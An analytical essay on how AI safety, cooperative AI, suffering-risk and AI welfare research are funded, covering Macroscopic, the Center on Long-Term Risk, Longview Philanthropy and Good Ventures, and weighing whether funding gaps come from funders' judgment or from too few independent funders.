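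CLR has a harder time winning support for its proposals on bargaining between AI systems. It wants AI companies to make their systems use "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how they bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before. For example, an AI system that manages a factory could commit to treating a threat against a worthless digital token exactly like a threat against the factory. An opponent that accepts this can win the same concessions by threatening the token, and if the bargaining fails, the opponent destroys only the token. This works only if the opponent believes the commitment and the arrangement doesn't encourage more threats. CLR is studying when these changes could backfire.

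Ridicule is another worry, especially for AI welfare, and it was part of Moskovitz's case against funding research on digital minds. Another participant in the discussion of Open Philanthropy's 2024 announcement said they would be very surprised if the research caused that kind of harm. Work on AI welfare could also make safety measures harder to adopt, because the public might oppose restrictions meant to keep people safe if it came to sympathize too readily with AI models. Longview Philanthropy acknowledges this danger in its call for research on digital minds.

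Caution in presenting ideas can also limit who enters a field. CLR's careful way of talking about s-risks left it with few ways to reach new people. In 2022 it had individual contact with more than 150 potential contributors and thought perhaps five to ten could become really valuable.

### Macroscopic and the groups it supports

Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. In May 2021 it committed $15 million to create the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's founding page listed Ruairi Donnelly, one of Macroscopic's founders, as a prospective trustee, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The foundation still credits the $15 million to Macroscopic on its website.

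The Swiss funder also supported the field directly, giving $3 million to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that develops game theory for advanced AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* describes a separate $500,000 grant to the same laboratory as the foundation's first major grant.

The foundation now called Macroscopic took the name Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of about $200 million, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. Some of its early money came from cryptocurrency. Donnelly had been FTX's chief of staff and took $562,000 of his salary as 11.2 million of the exchange's tokens, which FTX sent to the foundation at his request, according to a press report carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The foundation also invested in Anthropic's first two major funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

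Manifund expects Macroscopic's giving to rise from $30 million in 2025 to $100 million in 2026, which would make it larger than SFF. But Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes the figure as up to $100 million a year in grants and investments combined. Macroscopic also funds animal welfare and work on fanatical ideologies, so the three fields could receive far less than the total, and it may still be a small funder of any one of them.

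The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *Transparency* page lists the Swiss funder Macroscopic among its institutional donors, without saying how much Macroscopic gave. The two organizations have long had close personal ties. Donnelly and Jonas Vollmer, both founders of Macroscopic, sat on CLR's board in 2022, with Donnelly as chair. Jesse Clifton led CLR until January 2025. He is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has helped pay for CLR's research on spite.

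These ties help when a field is hard for outsiders to judge. A grantmaker who has led s-risk research can evaluate an unusual proposal much faster than someone who must first learn what a surrogate goal is (a harmless target, like the digital token, that an AI system offers in place of what it really values). But a new group that thinks CLR is taking the wrong approach may have to persuade people who helped choose that approach.

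The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has run short of money despite having a specialized donor. In its appeal for 2023, it attributed a shortfall to unspecified "recent events", probably the collapse of FTX. It had cut its planned budget by 30 percent, and staff had volunteered for pay cuts to make its money last six months. It sought $2.17 million to extend that to a year and reverse some of the cuts.

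The appeal for 2026 was much smaller, at $400,000. CLR wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, a strategy researcher and a community coordinator while keeping a year's reserves. By then it was also short of people. Mia Taylor, the research director, left in August, after Clifton, and other departures had already forced CLR to cut back its community building. The $400,000 was less than half a percent of Macroscopic's annual maximum, so the public appeal doesn't show that CLR's specialized donor lacked the money. Macroscopic may have wanted CLR to find other donors, or may have rated the expansion below its other options.

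### Who filled the space in AI welfare?

When Good Ventures decided against funding digital minds, Berger invited other donors to contact Open Philanthropy about opportunities in the field. By 2025, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund were jointly inviting applications for research fellowships, career changes and applied projects through Longview Philanthropy's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*. The announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, described the area as seriously overlooked for years but now attracting interest. Anthropic had devoted 22 of the 123 pages in a report on its Claude 4 models to whether the models might matter morally. The Navigation Fund has since passed its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

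The consortium did not have enough money for every project its staff liked. After the call closed, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* advertised about $2.5 million in staff-vetted projects that were ready to start but still lacked funding. This is good evidence of a funding shortage, because Longview had examined the projects and wanted them funded. But Longview was also trying to attract donors, and it called talent the field's main bottleneck on the same page. The field could have some good projects that lack money and still have too few good projects overall.

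Longview Philanthropy opened another call in 2026, with typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million. The largest of these would nearly equal the entire $2.5 million left unfunded earlier, so Longview evidently expected to be able to support much larger projects. It also offered researchers $55,000 to $150,000 a year for one or two years. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, the grantmaker in charge asked for more work on what a good or bad experience could mean for an AI model, a question he considered more neglected than whether models are conscious.

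Individual donors can also give through Longview Philanthropy, but it mainly offers its digital minds fund to people giving over $100,000. By contrast, its public fund, which concentrates on catastrophic risks, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to their donors, so outsiders can't easily tell how much money has gone to AI welfare or how many people gave it.

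Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit, is one of the few organizations dedicated to AI sentience and wellbeing. Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc*, which includes an AI-generated summary of the group's finances, lists its 2024 revenue as $762,200 and its annual budget as $300,000. It also reports that no single funder provided half the revenue. If the summary is right, Eleos had a fairly healthy mix of donors in the year Good Ventures stayed out. A budget of that size would pay for a small team but not for much computing power or a large program of experiments. Eleos was later looking for help with events, including a possible workshop for legal experts, according to MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*.

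AI companies have become another source of jobs, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind both hiring people to work on digital minds. Anthropic also lets its models leave some conversations. Company researchers can examine models that outsiders can't, and may be able to change how the company trains them. But their employer has a financial stake in what they find, since acting on strong evidence that its product could suffer would be expensive. Independent groups would still need grants to check the companies' conclusions.

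### Should the field recruit widely?

More money for AI welfare may not help if it attracts people to the wrong questions. A reader of a fundraising post by Longview Philanthropy said he was only barely positive about its digital minds fund, though he held this view weakly and had not studied the fund closely. He expected it to support miscellaneous research and general recruitment, but he wanted it to start from its long-term goal and work backward to what people should do now.

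His example was von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that would copy themselves and spread through the universe. If they one day fill it with digital minds, what those minds are like could matter far more than the welfare of today's chatbots. By his standards, general recruitment was worth approximately nothing, because he worried that new recruits would study whether current models are conscious and never think about the probes, and he doubted that anyone could steer them toward the long-term questions later.

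Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages the fund, replied that he shared the long-term goal. He would probably put the reader's favored projects near the top of his list, but he thought broader research and recruitment were also among the best ways to reach that goal. He gave some weight to preventing an AI takeover too, though less.

Another commenter defended broad recruitment in more detail, arguing that a political decision will probably determine which minds people create in large numbers. To influence that decision, the commenter said, the field needs a reputation for good research, a clear understanding of the main disagreements, and trusted relationships with the people who will make it. Studying near-term AI systems is a way to build all three, on this view. The reader admitted that he didn't know what the field should be doing now, and that he knew of no great opportunities that Freitas-Groff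 was failing to fund.

The reader's worry is reasonable, because people tend to keep working on the questions they were trained to answer. But a field that recruits only people who already think about von Neumann probes is unlikely to grow large enough to influence governments. Longview Philanthropy partly addressed his worry in its 2026 call. It preferred applicants who understood how digital minds relate to catastrophic risks, and was less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind. Longview could test who is right by checking what fellows are working on two or three years after each fellowship, and whether people making decisions about AI use that work.

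### Cure or new dependence?

The three fields have developed differently since specialized funders took them up.

| Field | Main specialized funders | Other support | Evidence of unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering risks | Macroscopic | Coefficient Giving, SFF, Community Foundation Ireland | CLR's 2023 budget cut and $400,000 appeal for 2026 |
| Cooperative AI | Macroscopic, through the Cooperative AI Foundation | Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, ARIA | No comparable figure |
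| AI welfare | Longview, Macroscopic | Astera Institute, AI companies, and Good Ventures possibly again since 2025 | $2.5 million in vetted projects without funding |

Cooperative AI best supports the view that specialists can end a field's neglect. In June 2026, five years after the Swiss commitment, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of large groups of interacting AI agents. Researchers anywhere could apply for grants of up to $300,000 or, in a second tier, up to $1 million. With these funders, a large science foundation, a company and a British government agency had joined a field that one private foundation had helped to establish.

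These funders might have come anyway, because AI agents that belong to different people increasingly deal with one another. Without the Cooperative AI Foundation, though, they would have had to find reviewers and define the research questions themselves. The call also covers only part of the original field. Its topics are simulated markets, how networks of agents fail, secure systems for identity and reputation, and ways to monitor agents already in use. Research on threats between AI systems far more capable than people would be harder to fit under these topics, so it may remain dependent on Macroscopic while the more practical questions attract new donors.

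Suffering risks look more like a case of continued dependence. CLR has several institutional donors, including Open Philanthropy, so the largest funder did not avoid the field entirely. SFF gave CLR $200,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*. That is half of what CLR was seeking for 2026. But CLR has much closer ties to Macroscopic than to its other donors, and a list of donors without amounts can't show whether CLR would survive if Macroscopic stopped funding it.

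The result is mixed in AI welfare. The field kept growing after Good Ventures ruled it out, and several donors now fund the work. Good Ventures, the largest donor, has been open to considering it again since October 2025, so the specialists had to manage without its money for little more than a year. But much of the funding passes through Longview's staff, so an applicant they reject may have few other places to apply, even if several donors contributed to the fund.

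The donors' finances may also be more closely linked than they seem. Macroscopic, Moskovitz and Tallinn all invested in Anthropic, which employs some of the people studying AI welfare. If they still hold large stakes, a fall in the company's value could shrink several of these fields' main sources of funding at once.

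## Funders' judgment or too few funders: how to tell

A funding gap comes from having too few funders if it would close or shrink a great deal were the same money split among several independent, equally competent funders. If those funders would also leave the work unfunded, the gap comes from their judgment of the work. We can't observe how the past ten years would have gone with Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune split among five families, so the evidence for either explanation has to be indirect.

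The total budget has to stay the same because a large enough one would close almost any funding gap, including some that should stay open. The funders have to be independent because five donors who follow the same adviser are in effect one funder. They also have to be equally competent because a newcomer might fund a weak project simply by failing to see its flaws.

### One funder or five

Suppose, for illustration, that any one funder would back a certain good but unusual project with probability 0.2. If five funders decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. Having more funders also makes harmful projects more likely to get funded. If any one funder would back a harmful project with probability 0.02, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.10.

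Out of 100 good proposals and 100 harmful ones, the five funders would therefore back 47 more good projects than a single funder would, and about eight more harmful ones. Having five funders is better unless a harmful project does more than six times as much harm as a good one does good.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied a similar trade-off in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). If each of two people approves a project with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*(2 − *p*) when either can approve it alone, and *p*² when both must agree. More bad projects are accepted when either person can approve alone, and more good ones are rejected when both must agree. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* makes the same comparison and assumes that individuals judge equally well under both arrangements, so the difference comes entirely from how they are organized.

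Within a large funder, a grant usually has to pass such a sequence of approvals. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant needs an investigator, one other approver and the donor. If each of the three approved the good project with probability 0.6 and the harmful one with probability 0.27, the chances of all three approving would be about 0.22 and 0.02, close to those of the single funder above. If any of the three could fund a project alone, the same opinions would give chances of 0.94 and 0.61, so nearly every good project and most harmful ones would be funded.

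More funders help only if they disagree. Five funders who think exactly alike give the good project the same 0.2 chance of funding as one. Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Scott Alexander's account of an early ACX Grants round, reports partial agreement among his five biology evaluators, whose ratings correlated at 0.55. If five funders' ratings of good projects were normally distributed with that correlation, the chance that at least one would back the project would be about 0.47, roughly halfway between the chances with identical and independent funders.

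The example also leaves out the budget. Raising every good project's chance of funding from 0.2 to 0.67 means paying for more than three times as many projects, and five funders sharing one funder's budget can't do that. Each has to be more selective, so about as many projects go unfunded as before, though not the same ones.

Suppose one in five competent funders would spend a tenth of its budget on a certain kind of work and the rest would spend nothing. If one funder holds $500 million, the work has a 20 percent chance of getting $50 million and an 80 percent chance of getting nothing. If five funders hold $100 million each and decide independently, the chance of getting nothing falls to 33 percent. The expected amount is $10 million in both cases. Splitting up the money therefore makes it less likely that a whole kind of work gets nothing, but it doesn't increase the average funding for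 unusual work.

### The unilateralist's curse

The rise in harmful projects from 0.02 to 0.10 is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts if their own estimate of its value is positive, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released rabbits, and it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm.

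In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person will wrongly go ahead 16 percent of the time, but at least one of five will do so 58 percent of the time. This happens even if nobody is selfish or biased. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to get further above the truth, even though the average of its estimates tends to get closer to it.

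This worry came up in the discussion of Good Ventures' 2024 announcement. A commenter doubted that the movement could have both the wider range of funders Moskovitz wanted and better public relations, since other donors might be less careful than Good Ventures. The commenter thought FTX's money had gone quickly to projects that looked bad and were bad, which hurt Open Philanthropy's reputation too. Moskovitz answered that spreading risk across funders reduces some risks, some of the time.

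Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their information, demand more evidence before acting alone, or defer to the group. For example, if the true values of possible actions vary around zero as widely as the errors in people's estimates do, two people should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1. A funder considering a risky campaign should be more cautious when many others could have paid for it and haven't.

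But deference among funders can keep the field from getting the projects that more funders were supposed to help fund. If the five funders in the earlier example voted and followed the majority, the good project's chance of funding would fall to about 6 percent, well below its chance with one funder. Majority votes work well when most voters are right, and here most of them underrate the project.

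Funders can reasonably defer to one another more on lobbying than on a theory of idealized agents. One group's lobbying mistake can hurt the whole field, while a failed theory project mostly wastes its own budget.

History gives some reason not to worry too much about the curse. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and dissidents seem responsible for a good deal of progress, and that their principle would probably have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, or that past societies may have been so conformist that they benefited from a push toward independent action. The second possibility fits AI safety funding fairly well, because a process that requires several people in a row to approve an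 unusual grant is already biased against it.

The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. If any one member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and too little gets done. A donor with more than half the money in a field has something close to a veto over projects too large for anyone else to fund.

### Did funders with other worldviews also decline?

If one funder rejects a project, support from another competent funder with different views is stronger evidence than a second rejection, because it shows that informed people disagree about the work. AI welfare passes this test easily, since Longview, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund supported it while Good Ventures would not. Technical safety also passes, since Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to expand there and says it is glad the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making grants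 independently.

Even MIRI turned down the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), so the group's own merits probably mattered. Open Philanthropy told CAIP that it doubted the group's political aptitude, but also said that money for 501(c)(4) organizations was scarce. Funders are split on pause campaigns. FLI supports PauseAI, while SFF gave PauseAI US nothing in its main 2024 round.

SFF's recommenders support agent foundations research, so not every funder has a low opinion of it. But MIRI had better reason than anyone to believe in the field, so its decision to close its own team is stronger evidence against the field than another outside refusal would be. Macroscopic, SFF and Coefficient Giving have all supported the Center on Long-Term Risk, so they apparently agree that work on suffering risks deserves some funding but disagree about how much.

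Safety funders mostly decline research on present harms, while the foundations behind Humanity AI support it. The two groups have different goals, so this difference doesn't show that either has misjudged a project.

Results are mixed for groups seeking money after their first grant. Arkose apparently fell just short of several funders' standards, while LTFF liked Apart's proposal but couldn't afford it. For university researchers without contacts, the Alignment Project's 60 awards show that reviewers who take open applications find work they want to fund. Large funders seem to have received few applications from Africa and Latin America, so the question hardly applies there.

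### Did staff recommend work that the donor refused?

If a funder's own experts want to make a grant and the donor says no, the experts' judgment of the work can't explain why it wasn't funded. This happened with digital minds, which Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore, and with some conservative policy groups.

Moskovitz made the distinction himself in the discussion of the Good Ventures announcement, when he explained why he was withdrawing from the rationality community. He wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). A donor is entitled to make that choice, but an equally competent donor with other preferences could have made the grants.

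There is no comparable sign that a donor vetoed funding for work on agent foundations or suffering risks. The staff's own doubts about agent foundations are on record, and Open Philanthropy supported the main organization working on suffering risks. Good Ventures has also paid for grants to university researchers, groups abroad and small new organizations, so it did not rule out these categories, though it may have refused particular projects within them. Research on present harms mostly falls outside the AI safety staff's goals, so they would have little reason to recommend it.

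Nobody outside Coefficient Giving knows whether its staff ever recommended funding a protest group that campaigns for an AI pause. No refusal is publicly known, but that is weak evidence because staff may not bother to ask for such a grant. The claim that outside donors can do 2 to 5 times better doesn't identify which grants were refused.

### Did spending more find work just as good?

A funder that has already found most of the good projects should see the quality of its grants fall when it spends more. Coefficient Giving's technical team reported no drop in quality when it tripled its grants, though it was judging its own work.

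Open Philanthropy's growing support for MIRI was the closest thing to this test in agent foundations. But much of that money paid for a different, engineering-heavy program, so it was not a fair test of spending more on theory.

Muehlhauser's long search for conservative policy projects was more discouraging, but the largest donor's reluctance may have kept people from starting such projects. So even if a search today gives poor results, the cause could be that there were too few funders in the past.

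The test gives no clear answer for academics, founders abroad and small groups that need their next grant. When SFF simulated larger budgets, most of the extra money went to existing grantees, and nobody outside AISI knows how good the 41 proposals were that the Alignment Project rejected at a late stage.

No funder has published a comparison of earlier and later grants for pause campaigns, suffering risks or AI welfare. Longview's $2.5 million of vetted but unfunded digital minds projects comes closest.

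### Did the gap close when new donors came?

Cooperative AI is the most positive case, since it went on to attract several new kinds of funder. Funding for AI welfare also grew without Good Ventures, but not enough to pay for all the projects Longview had vetted.

Astralis and other European donors have made funding easier to get for think tanks that can't rely on American money, but no comparable donor has appeared for Latin America. In US politics, pause campaigns received little of the new money from Anthropic. The new donors may have doubts about protest, or few of them may want a pause.

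Agent foundations and suffering risks still depend on few donors, despite SFF's larger 2026 round and Macroscopic's years of support.

These comparisons can't easily separate the effect of more funders from the effect of more money, because new donors usually bring both. A gap may close because total funding has grown, not because more people are making decisions. One way to tell is to look at who pays. If the old funder starts supporting the work once its budget grows, money was the obstacle. If its budget grows and it still declines, while a much smaller newcomer funds the work, the number of independent funders probably mattered more. In AI welfare, newcomers paid and the larger donor did not, which suggests that the number of funders mattered. In technical safety, the old funder itself expanded its support after hiring more people, which suggests that a shortage of staff had been the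 obstacle.

### Causes by kind of work

The table combines these tests with the evidence from earlier sections. "Main" marks a cause that probably explains much of the gap, and "part" marks a smaller contribution. A dash means there is little sign of that cause, and "unclear" means it could matter but the evidence isn't enough to tell.

| Kind of work | Judgment | Donor preference | Law | Capacity | Missing applicants | Network access | Confidence |
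|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, 2024 | – | – | – | Main | – | Part | High |
| Agent foundations | Main | – | – | Part | Part | Part | Medium |
| Pause campaigns and protest | Main | Unclear | – | – | Unclear | – | Low |
| Lobbying for AI laws | Main | Part | Part | Part | – | Unclear | Medium |
| Conservative AI policy, until late 2025 | Part | Main | – | – | Main | Part | Medium |
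| University researchers outside the network | Part | – | – | Main | Part | Main | Medium |
| Research on present harms | Main | – | – | – | – | Unclear | High |
| Work outside the English-speaking countries | Unclear | Part | Part | Part | Main | Main | Medium |
| Organizations after their first small grant | Part | – | – | Main | – | Part | Low |
| Suffering risks | Main | – | – | Unclear | Part | Part | Low |
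| AI welfare, 2024–2025 | – | Main | – | – | Part | Unclear | High |

If a fund likes a project but spends its money on others, the case counts under judgment, since the fund ranked the others higher. The donor preference column includes cases where the grantee can't accept a particular donor's money, as with some European think tanks. "Capacity" means the funder's ability to find and evaluate projects.

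A "main" under judgment means that funders' judgment is the main reason for the gap, not that the judgment is correct. Funders may be wrong about agent foundations or protest, and if they are, more funders would give that work more chances of being funded. The confidence level applies only to the explanation of the gap. For example, it is high for present harms because safety funders openly choose projects by their effect on catastrophic risk, whether or not they should.

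Confidence is low for pause campaigns because the donor's private views could matter as much as the staff's doubts, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed. It is also low for organizations after their first grant, because the evidence comes mainly from a few histories, most of them told by the organizations themselves.

### Funders copy one another

Agreement among funders would mean little if they were all repeating one funder's opinion. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander admits that grantmakers rely heavily on one another. When a promising AI safety group applied to him, he wondered why a larger and more experienced foundation hadn't already funded it, and whether he should second-guess the experts. He tried to assess every application on its merits, but still gave priority to those with an earlier grant from the technology billionaire Patrick Collison.

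Some applicants asked him for any sum at all so that they could mention his support to richer donors. He worried that his choices might influence far more money than he gave. One of SFF's recommenders similarly told CAIP that they were mainly deferring to people in Washington. Refusals influence other funders as endorsements do, and if the best-informed funder rejects a group, others may treat the rejection as a judgment of its merit.

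In the invented example, funders decline 80 percent of good projects and 98 percent of harmful ones. Suppose a new donor thinks a project is equally likely to be good or harmful, then learns that one of these funders has declined it. The chance that the project is good should fall only from 50 to 45 percent, because these funders decline most good projects too. Five independent refusals would lower it to 27 percent. But if four of the five funders had just followed the first, the chance should stay at 45 percent, and a donor who treated the five refusals as independent would be far too pessimistic.

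Funders can also agree because they all noticed the same real strength or flaw. Alexander took his biology evaluators' agreement as a sign that they knew something, since his own guesses correlated with their ratings at only 0.15. But three proposals received the highest possible rating from one evaluator and the lowest from another. A funder with only one of those evaluators would not have seen the disagreement.

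Shared advice also links funders. The donors Coefficient Giving advises make their own decisions, but they learn about many projects from the same people, so all of them are likely to miss a project those people haven't noticed. Coefficient Giving welcomes advisers who work independently of it and says other funders can correct its blind spots.

This objection weakens the test of whether other funders also declined, but doesn't make it useless. A funder who says yes knowing that others have refused is probably not copying them. Refusals are the strongest evidence when they come from people with different sources and clearly different aims, as MIRI and Open Philanthropy had when they turned down CAIP. Even in that case, the eight refusals are weaker evidence than eight separate investigations would have been.

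### Whose judgment counts?

A deeper problem is that funders help decide what counts as good judgment. A donor hires staff who share its priorities, and those staff support researchers who later become advisers and reviewers. Ambitious young people study what the donor funds. After ten years, most recognized experts may sincerely agree with the donor, but a donor with other views might have produced different experts.

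The definition at the start of this section specifies that funders are equally competent but not what they want. Five donors who care only about preventing catastrophe would all turn down an audit of a bank's lending software, while five chosen at random from large American foundations might well include one who would pay for it. Whether research on present harms has too few funders therefore depends on which funders one imagines adding. The choice matters less for agent foundations, because its supporters and most of its critics want the same outcome but disagree about whether the research will help.

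The number of funders also depends partly on what existing funders do. In the Good Ventures discussion, Oliver Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on SFF and had declined to help pay for developing Lightspeed Grants, which he had designed to attract donors besides Tallinn. Another commenter replied that a second funder that depended on Open Philanthropy's money would hardly be independent. Habryka explained that he had wanted help with the cost of building the system, not money to give away, but acknowledged that it wasn't crazy for Open Philanthropy to think Tallinn should pay.

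Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that the staff might have discouraged such work, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He had thought the field was gaining a range of funders when FTX appeared. After FTX collapsed, he became preoccupied with the problem again. If Habryka's account is right, an ordinary judgment about one infrastructure project may have helped keep the number of funders small, and so affected many later decisions about other work.

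This makes it impossible to separate the effects of judgment and structure neatly, but the distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. If informed staff who share the donor's goals have studied the work and rejected it, better evidence or a donor with different goals might get it funded, but hiring more staff of the same kind probably wouldn't. If nobody has studied the work, hiring more staff could be enough.

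### Records that would settle the open cases

The most useful new evidence would be funders' published reasons for rejecting each kind of work. Each year, a funder could report how many proposals of each kind it received, how many it investigated, and how many it declined for each reason: the proposal fell below its bar, the donor objected, the law prevented the grant, or nobody had time. It could merge small categories to protect applicants. Muehlhauser's four reasons why good groups still have funding gaps show that staff already think in these terms.

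The key figure for pause campaigns would be the number of groups that staff wanted to support but did not formally recommend because they expected the donor to refuse. A funder may be unwilling to publish this number, but it could let an outside researcher see the records and report only the totals. For lobbying, the report should separate doubts about a group's skill from the shortage of donors who can give to a 501(c)(4), because Open Philanthropy gave CAIP both reasons.

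Funders could also measure how much they copy one another. A fund that knows which proposals other funders have refused could hide this from a random half of its evaluators. If the evaluators who saw the refusals scored the same proposals much lower, the fund would know that some of the apparent agreement among funders was copying. Lightcone Commons could try this, since it has already imported applications from other funds.

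Rejection records would miss most of the problem for small organizations and for work outside the English-speaking countries, because many founders never apply. Funders could pay some of these founders to prepare proposals, and evaluators who didn't know about the payments could score those proposals alongside ordinary applications. If the paid proposals still scored poorly, funders would have better grounds for saying that good projects are scarce.
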